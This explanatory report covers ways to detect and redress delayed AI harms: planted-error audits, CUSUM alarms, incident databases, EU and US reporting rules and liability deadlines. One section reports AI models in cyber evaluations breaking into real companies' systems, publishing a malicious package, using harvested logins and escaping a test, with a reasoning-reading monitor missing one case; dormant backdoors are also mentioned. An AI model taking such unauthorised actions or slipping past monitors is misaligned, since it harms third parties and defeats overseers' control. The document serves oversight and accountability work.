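Managers often count the mistakes that people correct when checking an AI's output. A fall in corrections may mean that the AI has improved or that the checkers have stopped looking for mistakes. Managers can tell the two apart by secretly adding known errors and counting how many the checkers catch.

Suppose checkers correct 40 real errors in January and catch 80 of 100 planted ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 40 / 0.8 = 50 real errors, and ten got through. In June the checkers correct only 20 real errors and catch only 40 of 100 planted ones. The estimate is still 20 / 0.4 = 50 real errors, so corrections fell because the checkers missed more errors (30 instead of ten), not because the AI improved.

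The calculation fails if the planted errors are easier or harder to find than the real ones. A hundred planted errors also give only a rough estimate, since a catch rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. Planting more would narrow the interval, but checkers who see errors constantly become suspicious and perform better than usual. Someone must also remove every planted error before it reaches a patient or customer.

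Such checks are still needed when people have been trained in AI literacy. Sánchez reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors who had received this training.

### An alarm for a drifting rate

Waiting for 820 cases before comparing any results wastes time if the damage is already obvious after 500. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls as they arrive and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

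Suppose that a group of hospitals performs 100 colonoscopies a month without AI. The normal detection rate is 28.4%, and the hospitals want to know if it falls to 22.4%. The midpoint is 25.4 detections a month. Each month they calculate

new total = previous total + 25.4 − detections this month,

and set the total to zero if it would be negative. They investigate when it reaches 10. In the series below, the true rate falls from month 4 onwards.

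| Month | Detections | 25.4 − detections | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | −3.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | +1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 30 | −4.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | +1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 23 | +2.4 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 26 | −0.6 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 21 | +4.4 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 22 | +3.4 | 11.0 (alarm) |

No single month looks alarming. The monthly count has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a rule that flagged any month two standard deviations below normal would trigger only at a count of 19 or fewer and would have missed this decline.

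The limit of 10 is a compromise, because a higher limit would reduce false alarms but delay true ones. By a standard approximation, a real fall to 22.4% would set off the alarm after about four months on average, and a fall to 25.4% after about a year. If nothing had changed, a false alarm would occur about once every eight years. That is tolerable for one chart, but a regulator running 100 of them would have about one false alarm a month.

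An alarm shows that the detection rate has probably changed, but not why. A larger share of women among the patients would lower the rate even if the doctors' skill had not changed, so hospitals should adjust the expected number for the patients they see. They must also measure the normal rate before the AI arrives, because a baseline measured two years later would already include the loss of skill.

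### Early indicators and how they mislead

Cancer deaths, pension shortfalls and other final outcomes may take decades to appear, so researchers look for measures that change earlier, such as the adenoma detection rate.

Such an indicator can improve without much change in the outcome. In a trial by Repici and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 mm, and the trial did not measure cancer cases or deaths. If AI mainly helps doctors find small growths that would never have become dangerous, the higher detection rate overstates its benefit. A fall in the rate could overstate the harm from lost skill for the same reason.

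The MASAI trial also counted the cancers that surfaced between two screening rounds. This indicator takes longer to collect but is more informative than detection alone, because a cancer that appears between rounds may be one that screening missed. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to conclude that AI had not made the rate unacceptably worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women were treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

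An indicator is especially unreliable when the AI changes it directly. Homework marks predicted exam results in the Chinese county until students began using AI to do their homework. Users' confidence is also unreliable. On the hardest problems in Hümmer and colleagues' study, participants' confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Before relying on an early indicator, an organisation should check it against final outcomes among the users who have had the AI longest, and check again when the AI changes.

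### Looking back through stored logs

When harm occurs immediately but nobody recognises it, existing records may already contain the evidence. Sánchez describes a sepsis-warning model that hospitals were already using when an outside evaluation found a problem that routine use had not revealed. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would rank the one with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

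Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show how quickly a look-back review can work and what it can miss. The company had been testing whether its Claude models could break into simulated computer systems. It told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and four models broke into real organisations' systems.

| Model | What happened | When | When Anthropic found it |
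|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Between April and July 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and used login details it collected to enter a security company's systems | Between April and July 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
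| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that it was real | June 2026 | 24 July 2026 |

The dates are incomplete. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the earliest of the three incidents found in July happened in April, but does not identify it. The June date comes from a letter to Anthropic from US congressman Greg Casar (2026). If that date is right, the April incident involved Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5.

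Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment. The review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach at first had noticed anything. Almost all of the delay therefore came before anyone searched the logs.

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. To have a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to review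 about 39% of the runs.

The July review missed the January incident because the automated search had overlooked a set of transcripts involving internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, which is investigating independently. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed them. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result is reassuring, but it depended on Anthropic's own model to judge transcripts of Anthropic's models.

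In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their actions reckless. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. A monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

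Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connection before the tests began could have prevented the incidents. It also says that real-time monitoring or a more thorough review of transcripts and network logs could have revealed the problem sooner.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, dates the Mythos 5 incident to 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed it. The reporting lag calculated from that entry would be zero, so a later reader could easily miss the delay.

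Look-back reviews work only while the logs exist. Reviewing financial advice from ten years ago would require keeping private conversations for ten years, and those could leak or end up in court. A company can limit the risk by keeping only a random sample that long, but then it could not find and compensate everyone who received the bad advice.

### What earlier detection is worth

Suppose an AI service has a million users and harms 2% of them each year, or 20,000 people. If the company discovers the harm after four years, 80,000 people have suffered it. If the company discovers it after one year and people then stop using the service, the total is 20,000, so earlier detection prevents 60,000 harms.

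The comparison group could be small. If 5% of people would suffer the same kind of loss without the AI and 7% suffer it with the AI, the sample-size formula gives about 2,200 people in each group. The company would have to withhold the service from one group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a harm that affects 20,000 people annually.

Better measurement can shorten the time needed to discover a harm and attribute it to its cause. But a one-year comparison will not detect an injury that appears only after three years unless an early indicator changes within that year.

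Switching off an AI because of a false alarm can also do harm. A screening programme that switched off an AI as useful as the one in the MASAI trial would find about 140 fewer cancers for every 100,000 women screened. An alarm should therefore usually lead first to a quick investigation, and to an immediate halt only when the possible harm is severe or irreversible.

Someone also has to act on what the measurements show. Casar's letter says that, by OpenAI's account, one of its teams noticed unauthorised communication by the models in late May, but nobody escalated it. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer.

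## Incident reports and how to read them

Tests and log searches show an organisation only what happens to its own staff and customers. Some harms are spread across so many organisations that none sees more than a case or two. Suppose an AI tool for writing up medical consultations leaves allergy warnings out of the notes at fifty clinics. Each clinic finds one mistake and probably blames a busy doctor, but someone who receives all fifty reports can see that they involve the same product. Horizon's victims had no such collection point, which is partly why they took a decade to find one another.

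### A signal from scattered reports

Drug regulators face the same difficulty, because a doctor may see a rare side effect only once. They gather reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, then search for conditions reported unusually often with one drug. One simple measure, the proportional reporting ratio, is the share of a drug's reports that name a condition divided by the same share for all other drugs.

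The same sum works for AI. Suppose that a regulator holds 1,000 reports about one companion chatbot, and 30 of them mention a user who stopped taking prescribed medicine. Of 10,000 reports about all other chatbots, 100 mention this. The ratio is

(30 / 1,000) / (100 / 10,000) = 3% / 1% = 3.

If reports about this chatbot resembled the rest, only about 10 would mention stopped medicine. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/30 − 1/1,000 + 1/100 − 1/10,000), or about 0.21, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 4.5. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain this result. Weaker signals need more caution, because a regulator that screens 2,000 pairs of product and condition should expect about 50 to have a confidence interval entirely above 1 by chance alone. The next step is to read the 30 reports to learn, for example, whether the users stopped their medicine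 before or after the chatbot discussed it.

### Why a ratio of 3 is not a rate

The calculation doesn't include the number of users. If the chatbot has 10 million users and the others have 20 million between them, it has 3 reports of stopped medicine per million users, while the others have 5. Its ratio is high only because its users report few other problems.

Publicity can move the ratio in either direction. If a newspaper story about stopped medicine prompts 30 more users to report old cases, the count becomes 60 of 1,030 and the ratio rises to 5.8, although no new harm has occurred. If 2,000 users instead report a service outage, the count becomes 30 of 3,000 and the signal disappears. Duplicates can also inflate the ratio. If the original 30 reports describe only ten events, three times each, removing the copies leaves 10 of 980 and a ratio of about 1.

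*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how publicity can lead to more publicity. A blog post from the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, a Guardian headline referred to the post as a "study". The database takes its incidents largely from the news, so such coverage could bring in more reports.

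The biggest problem with using incident reports to detect delayed harm is that people don't report harms they haven't noticed, such as a loss in their savings. The ratio also compares AI products only with one another. If every diagnostic tool eroded doctors' skills at the same pace, each would have a ratio of about 1, however serious the damage. Finding a harm that all the products share requires a comparison with people who don't use them.

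### What AI incident databases contain

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database or to AIAAIC, a similar collection. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that both review submissions before publishing them and offer no incentive to report. By October 2025, the AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, or more than four reports per incident on average. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), it stores incidents and reports separately and records when each incident happened, when the press covered it and when someone submitted the report. This structure helps prevent double counting.

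According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), databases built from news stories favour sudden, dramatic events that the press reports in English, and under-represent chronic and diffuse harm.

Their own case study shows how little a total may mean. They searched the AI Incident Database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 entries for 2024, covering an estimated 2 harmful conversations, and 12 for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025. Of the 2025 entries, six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were broad accounts, including one based on OpenAI's own statement about its users. The jump in estimated conversations therefore comes from a few entries that each cover many conversations, and is weak evidence of how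 fast the harm grew.

Abraham and colleagues checked the database against a better source, the reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California must file within ten days of any collision. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, and it rose to no more than 0.20 after allowing for a delay of up to six months.

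Some mismatch is unsurprising, because monthly counts this small vary a lot by chance and the database includes cases that wouldn't be in a collision register, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software. But the database also showed a misleading rise in self-driving incidents after the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, because the suspension attracted press attention. Cruise's collisions actually fell from between six and eight a month to almost none.

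### From incident to press report

Abraham and colleagues found from 75 cases that self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the press. The curve they fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. Since 2021, deepfakes have surfaced faster than self-driving incidents, with a median delay of one day and a mean of 17 days, although delays for deepfake incidents before 2019 were often several years.

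These figures probably understate the delay for slow harms. The researchers discarded delays of more than five years and records in which the report predated the incident, which together usually made up 8% to 13% of records. An error like Horizon's, which went unrecognised for 19 years, could easily be missing from the data. The data also include only incidents already reported. An incident that happened one year before the data end appears only if it was reported within that year.

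The dates themselves may also be wrong, as with the Mythos 5 break-in, which the database dates to the day of its disclosure.

### Why the latest year looks low

Suppose AI causes 100 incidents every year. The press reports 40 by the end of the same year, 70 by the end of the next, 90 a year later and all 100 the year after that. At the end of 2026, a database would show 100 incidents for 2023, 90 for 2024, 70 for 2025 and 40 for 2026. AI would appear to have become much safer, although the number of incidents each year had stayed the same. A year later, the database would show 70 incidents for 2026, and 2027 would look safest, with 40.

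Abraham and colleagues corrected for this by scaling up recent deepfake counts, multiplying the latest month's count by as much as five. At that multiple, a single extra report adds five incidents to the estimate. Actuaries use more systematic corrections, but these need several years of past reporting data.

Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals, because a constant bias cancels out. If a database always contains 2% of incidents, a doubling in the count means incidents have doubled. Late reporting makes the bias vary, since the newest period is always the least complete. They estimate exposure separately from harm, and recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

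Raw incident counts can also rise because more people are using the product. Ten times as many users can produce more incidents even if the product has become safer, so a rising count can exaggerate the danger. Missing late reports hide part of it, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

### Reports about medical devices

US medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days of learning of them. This requirement covers AI diagnostic tools that the FDA regulates as devices. Because reporting is mandatory, these reports depend less on press interest, but the FDA warns that they cannot establish how often a problem occurs.

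They are also a poor way to find fading skills. If an AI system marks growths correctly for two years and the doctor then misses one while working without it, no device has malfunctioned. The reporting duty mostly doesn't apply to general chatbots because their developers do not sell them as medical devices. Mengesha and colleagues report that the FDA had approved no chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder by May 2026, and that people were using general chatbots as health tools instead.

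### European duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains three relevant duties, but only one of them has much practical force today.

| Duty | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Monitor systems after sale (Article 72) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Formally applies since August 2026, but with little effect yet |
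| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Same as Article 72 |

High-risk systems include AI for hiring, education and credit assessment, and AI built into products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define these systems and set most of their requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

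The postponement does not mention Articles 72 and 73, so they took effect on the Act's general start date. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. Another provision exempts systems already on the market when those rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. On a plain reading, a private employer's hiring tool that goes on sale today may never fall under either article if its design does not change significantly. The exemption is badly suited to delayed harm, because the oldest systems have had the most time to cause it. Frequent updates may bring many of them under the rules.

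The reporting duty for general-purpose models has already led to at least one disclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, about the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

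### Whether gradual harm counts as an incident

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague.

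The word "indirectly" means the definition can cover some delayed harms, but it fits others poorly. The table shows how the definition's wording applies to examples, regardless of whether the Act covers the system involved.

| Delayed harm | Would it count? |
|---|---|
| Software rejects one group of job applicants more often | Probably, if this breaches EU equality law |
| A doctor whose skill has faded misses a tumour | Unclear, because the AI may have worked as intended |
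| A pupil never learns to write an essay | Probably not |
| A saver retires £51,800 short after bad advice | Unclear, because this depends on whether lost savings are harm to property |
| A backdoor lies undiscovered in a model | Not until it leads to one of the listed outcomes |

The European Commission's draft guidance treats misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents, according to the law firm Hunton. A slow decline in an AI system's accuracy could therefore qualify, at least once it had caused serious harm. It is harder to count it as an incident when the people using the system become less accurate.

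Article 73 generally gives providers no more than 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. Latham & Watkins notes that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a provider that takes seven months to notice a problem, as Anthropic did with its January 2026 break-in, could still report on time.

Article 72 is more promising for detecting slow harm, because it requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. But it does not specify a method. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

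Even good reports may not reveal a pattern unless someone combines them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on general-purpose models go to the AI Office, and that nobody has a mandate to pool or publish them. Fifty clinics in ten countries could each prompt a report without anyone calculating a ratio from the combined reports.

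### American state rules

In July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports on general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several American states have since passed their own laws. California's applies to a handful of leading developers and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires public disclosure. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that gives leading developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Reports under these laws could reveal a backdoor after a serious attack, but the laws are not designed to detect fading skills or poor pension advice.

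### A confidential database modelled on aviation

American pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of reports a year to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details, and people who file reports get limited protection from penalties. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, proposes a similar national database for AI with two tracks. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, and a new law would require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

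The idea has wide support. In July 2026 a group that included insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI recommended a voluntary version. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who are sceptical that insurers can regulate AI, want regulators to require standardised data collection, because their study of cyber insurance suggests that insurers will not produce the data by themselves. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey see less need for intervention. They expect an AI insurance market to develop much as the cyber market did, and note that existing policies already pay some AI claims. CSIS replies that better data would bring that market years sooner.

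CSIS expects actuaries to estimate base rates once enough incidents accumulate, but they can do so only if the database also records exposure. Thirty reports about a billing tool could come from 10,000 invoices or 10 million. CSIS quotes a survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, in which insurers describe themselves as "remote to insureds' use of AI". The database's operators could reduce this problem by asking participating companies for monthly usage figures, even in months without an incident.

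The comparison with aviation also fails for delayed harm. A pilot usually knows about a near miss within seconds, while a company whose chatbot gives poor pension advice may have nothing to report for decades. Anonymity would make it harder to attribute harm later, since an investigator could not go back and ask what happened to the people involved. CSIS also wants the law to protect severe-incident reports from disclosure in court. That would encourage companies to be candid but could deprive victims of evidence. One compromise would be to protect the reports but let courts obtain the underlying logs.

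CSIS argues that sharing reports of AI incidents is safer than sharing reports of software flaws, because an account of an AI approving a false invoice gives attackers nothing useful. This seems right for many ordinary mistakes, but it is wrong for a backdoor, because a report that included the trigger would show attackers how to use it.

### Records needed to trace the cause

An incident report can show that a product deserves investigation, but proving that the product harmed a particular person takes detailed records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice that asks developers to reconstruct the chain of events behind a serious incident and describe the outputs that led to it. Developers can do this years later only if someone has kept the records.

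| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether the person used the version that later proved faulty |
| Prompt and any attached documents | Whether the system had the relevant facts |
| Output | What the system told the person |
| Human action | Whether someone followed, changed or ignored the output |
| Outcome and its date | Whether a loss followed, and how large it was |

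Saving only the model is not enough, because many systems are partly random and can answer the same prompt differently the next day. The human action and the outcome are the hardest to record. The developer usually has the prompt and output, while a hospital or employer knows what happened next. They need a shared reference number for each case to connect these records.

The AI Act will require companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years, but these requirements are among those postponed to 2027 and 2028. Six months is far too short for delayed harm. If reporting lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of three years, the share of claims still to come after *t* years is e^(−*t*/3), which is 85% after six months, 14% after six years and 4% after ten. If the harm builds up over many uses, companies could delete the earliest and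 most informative records even with a ten-year limit.

Long retention conflicts with European data protection law, which allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it. People can also ask companies to erase their data. The law makes an exception for data needed in legal claims, but this probably doesn't justify keeping every conversation in case somebody sues.

The 2026 amendment lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in an AI system, but they must delete the data once they correct the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A company that repairs its hiring software may therefore have to destroy data that earlier applicants would need to show that it discriminated against them.

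Companies can ease the conflict by handling each type of record differently. Model versions and settings contain little personal data, so a developer could keep them for decades. An independent body could hold the key that links names to stored conversations and release it only for an investigation or a claim. For general chatbots, the developer could offer each user a copy of important advice, with the model version and a digital signature to show that nobody had altered it. The developer could then delete its own copy, but the user would have to keep theirs for as long as the harm might take to appear.

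## How long victims have to sue, and what they must prove

To hold someone liable for a delayed harm, a victim must sue in time and prove what caused it. Both become harder as the years pass, and good records no longer help once the law bars the claim.

A limitation period is the time a victim has to sue. If it starts on the day of the injury, a victim can lose the right to sue before noticing anything wrong. Many legal systems therefore have a discovery rule, under which the period starts when the victim knew, or should have known, of the harm and its likely cause. This rule alone would leave companies open to claims indefinitely, so legislators often add a longstop, a final deadline that applies whether or not the victim knew.

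Suppose victims have three years from discovery to sue, with a longstop that bars claims ten years after the injury. Someone injured in 2027 who finds out in 2031 has until 2034. If they find out in 2036, they have only until 2037, and if they find out in 2038, they cannot sue.

### What the new EU directive covers

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It lists software as a product, and its preamble states that this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). Lawyers had disputed whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

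The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products. An AI system released earlier could come under the new rules if its developer substantially modifies it, because the preamble treats such a product as essentially new.

Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they do not use for work. The directive excludes property used only for work, and companies cannot claim for their own losses. The preamble also rules out claims based only on financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy. The directive therefore does not cover a saver with a poor pension or a job applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software, although both may have claims under other laws. In a current example of an excluded loss,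 JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who hand their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

Physical injuries from bad advice are a harder case, because the preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot developer could make the same argument about a dangerous answer. The injured user could reply that the answer came from running the software, and the preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". No court has yet settled this under the new directive.

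Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on carelessness, which can include claims for financial loss. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, but a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

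### Three years from knowledge, ten from launch

Under the Product Liability Directive, victims have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should reasonably have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The three years start only once all three conditions are met. A patient may know about a missed tumour for years before learning that the software was faulty.

The longstop is ten years, and it runs from the date the product went on the market, not from the date of use or injury. This matters a great deal for a product that stays in use. With reporting lags averaging three years, as in the earlier example of deleted logs, only 4% of claims arrive more than ten years after the use that caused them. But if people use a product evenly for the ten years after its launch, the share of their claims that arrive after the longstop is

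(3/10) × (1 − e^(−10/3)) = 29%.

If the developer replaces the product after one year and the replacement has its own longstop, the share for the original version is about 4% again.

The ten-year longstop restarts only after a substantial modification, however, so ordinary updates leave the original deadline in place. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. A developer that listed its planned upgrades in that assessment might therefore keep the original deadline. If a routine update introduced a flaw in year nine, victims could have only one year to sue. According to the preamble, an AI system's continuous learning can also amount to a substantial modification, but a claimant would have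 to show when the system had changed enough to qualify.

The longstop, or final deadline for suing, rises from ten years to 25 for people who could not sue in time because a personal injury was slow to appear. This extension does not cover damage to property or data.

### Access to evidence

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, for example because it lacked legally required logging.

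If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. A claimant who still faces excessive technical difficulty need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty and does not require the claimant to explain them. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

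These rules help less when evidence has disappeared, because a court can order a defendant to disclose only what it has. A developer that lawfully deleted its logs after six months may have nothing to hand over. The directive also does not regulate disclosure by third parties. In a claim against a software developer, the hospital's records may be as important as the developer's, and access to them depends on national law.

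Developers escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that is especially relevant to dormant flaws. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company itself knew. A developer with a backdoored model would have to show that no existing method could have found the backdoor, which will become harder as scanners improve. The law firm Covington (2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep this defence, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft law omits it.

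### Which countries are ready

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. By late summer, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress.

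Germany has since joined the three, after its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky. Victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules, which have no 25-year longstop, or sue the state for its delay.

National rules will still differ after every country has implemented the directive. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", which would help claimants but may conflict with the directive.

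### English and American deadlines

The directive does not apply in England, although CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must implement it. Under the Limitation Act 1980, the main English statute, victims of personal injury caused by negligence have three years to sue from the injury or from when they knew of it, whichever is later. These claims have no longstop (a final deadline that applies even if the victim did not know of the injury), and judges can allow late claims. Claims against a manufacturer under the no-fault product rules have a ten-year longstop.

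For other losses caused by negligence, claimants have six years from the damage or three years from when they could have known about it, whichever is later. A longstop bars any claim 15 years after the negligent act, even if the damage has not yet happened. Claims for breach of contract normally expire after six years, with no extension for late discovery. If the defendant deliberately concealed the facts, the time limit does not start until the victim could reasonably have discovered them, and the longstop does not apply.

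American rules vary by state. The basic period for personal injury claims is one year in Tennessee and six in Maine. Some states also set a final deadline for product claims, such as 15 years from the sale in Texas, but California has no general one. Most states give children extra time. In California, the two-year period for an ordinary injury claim usually starts when the child turns 18. Medical claims are often more restricted, and in New York a child's extra time ends ten years after the malpractice.

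Having more time to sue does not help victims if the law does not recognise their injury. American courts have generally rejected claims for poor teaching since a California case in 1976, so a pupil who never learned to write because of AI would probably lose a lawsuit at any age.

### Three late claims

| Late harm | EU directive | English negligence law |
|---|---|---|
| Software misses a cancer | Covered if the software was defective; longstop of 10 years, or possibly 25 | 3 years from knowledge, no longstop |
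| AI advice reduces a pension | Not covered | 6 years from the loss or 3 from knowledge; 15-year longstop |
| A dormant flaw leads to damage in a home | Covered; 10-year longstop | 6 years from the damage or 3 from knowledge; 15-year longstop |

Suppose a diagnostic tool goes on sale in the EU in early 2027 and misses a tumour in 2034. If the patient learns of the tumour and the defect in 2036, they must sue by early 2037, ten years after the sale, even though three years from discovery would run to 2039. The 25-year longstop does not apply, because the patient was able to sue within the first ten years. If the tumour came to light only in 2038, the patient could sue until 2041, provided the court accepted that an undetected tumour is a slow-developing injury. Under New York's special rule for missed cancers, patients have two and a half years from discovery to sue, but usually no more than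 seven years from the mistake.

If the software worked but the doctor missed the tumour because their skills had faded, the patient would probably have to sue the doctor or hospital for negligence. The patient would need to show that the care was substandard, but not why. The hospital would then pay for a harm that the AI contributed to. If AI eroded the skills of a whole profession, courts might come to expect less of doctors working without it, and some of these claims would fail.

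The saver who lost £51,800 to high charges has much worse prospects. In England, the longstop for the original advice would expire when the saver was 50, which is 15 years before retirement. A saver who discovered the charges after ten years would still meet that deadline. But the developer could argue that the three-year period had started long before, because anyone could have compared the charges in a few minutes. The saver would also have to prove that the developer of a general chatbot owed a duty of care, which the developer could dispute if it had warned users not to rely on the answers.

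A heating controller that goes on sale in 2027 could contain a dormant software flaw that an attacker later uses to switch off a home's heating in winter, causing the pipes to burst. If this happens in 2035, the directive lets the homeowner claim from the manufacturer, and the attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update while it still controls the software. A homeowner who carelessly ignored an available update may receive less. If the attack happens in 2038, the right to claim under the directive has already expired, even though the damage is new.

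The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that manufacturers must now warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw. These warnings could help show what a manufacturer knew and when, but they do not extend the deadline for suing.

### When several models and people contributed

Suppose one company develops a model, another adapts it to read scans, and a hospital sets the model's sensitivity. A doctor then accepts a wrong answer from the model. The developer has replaced the model twice by the time the patient sues.

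Under the directive, if the developer and the adapting company are both liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and the two companies can divide the cost between themselves later. The doctor's mistake does not reduce what the companies owe the patient. A company that substantially modified the model outside the developer's control also counts as a manufacturer, unless it proves that the defect was in a part it did not change. The patient must still connect the injury to a defect in the version that was in use.

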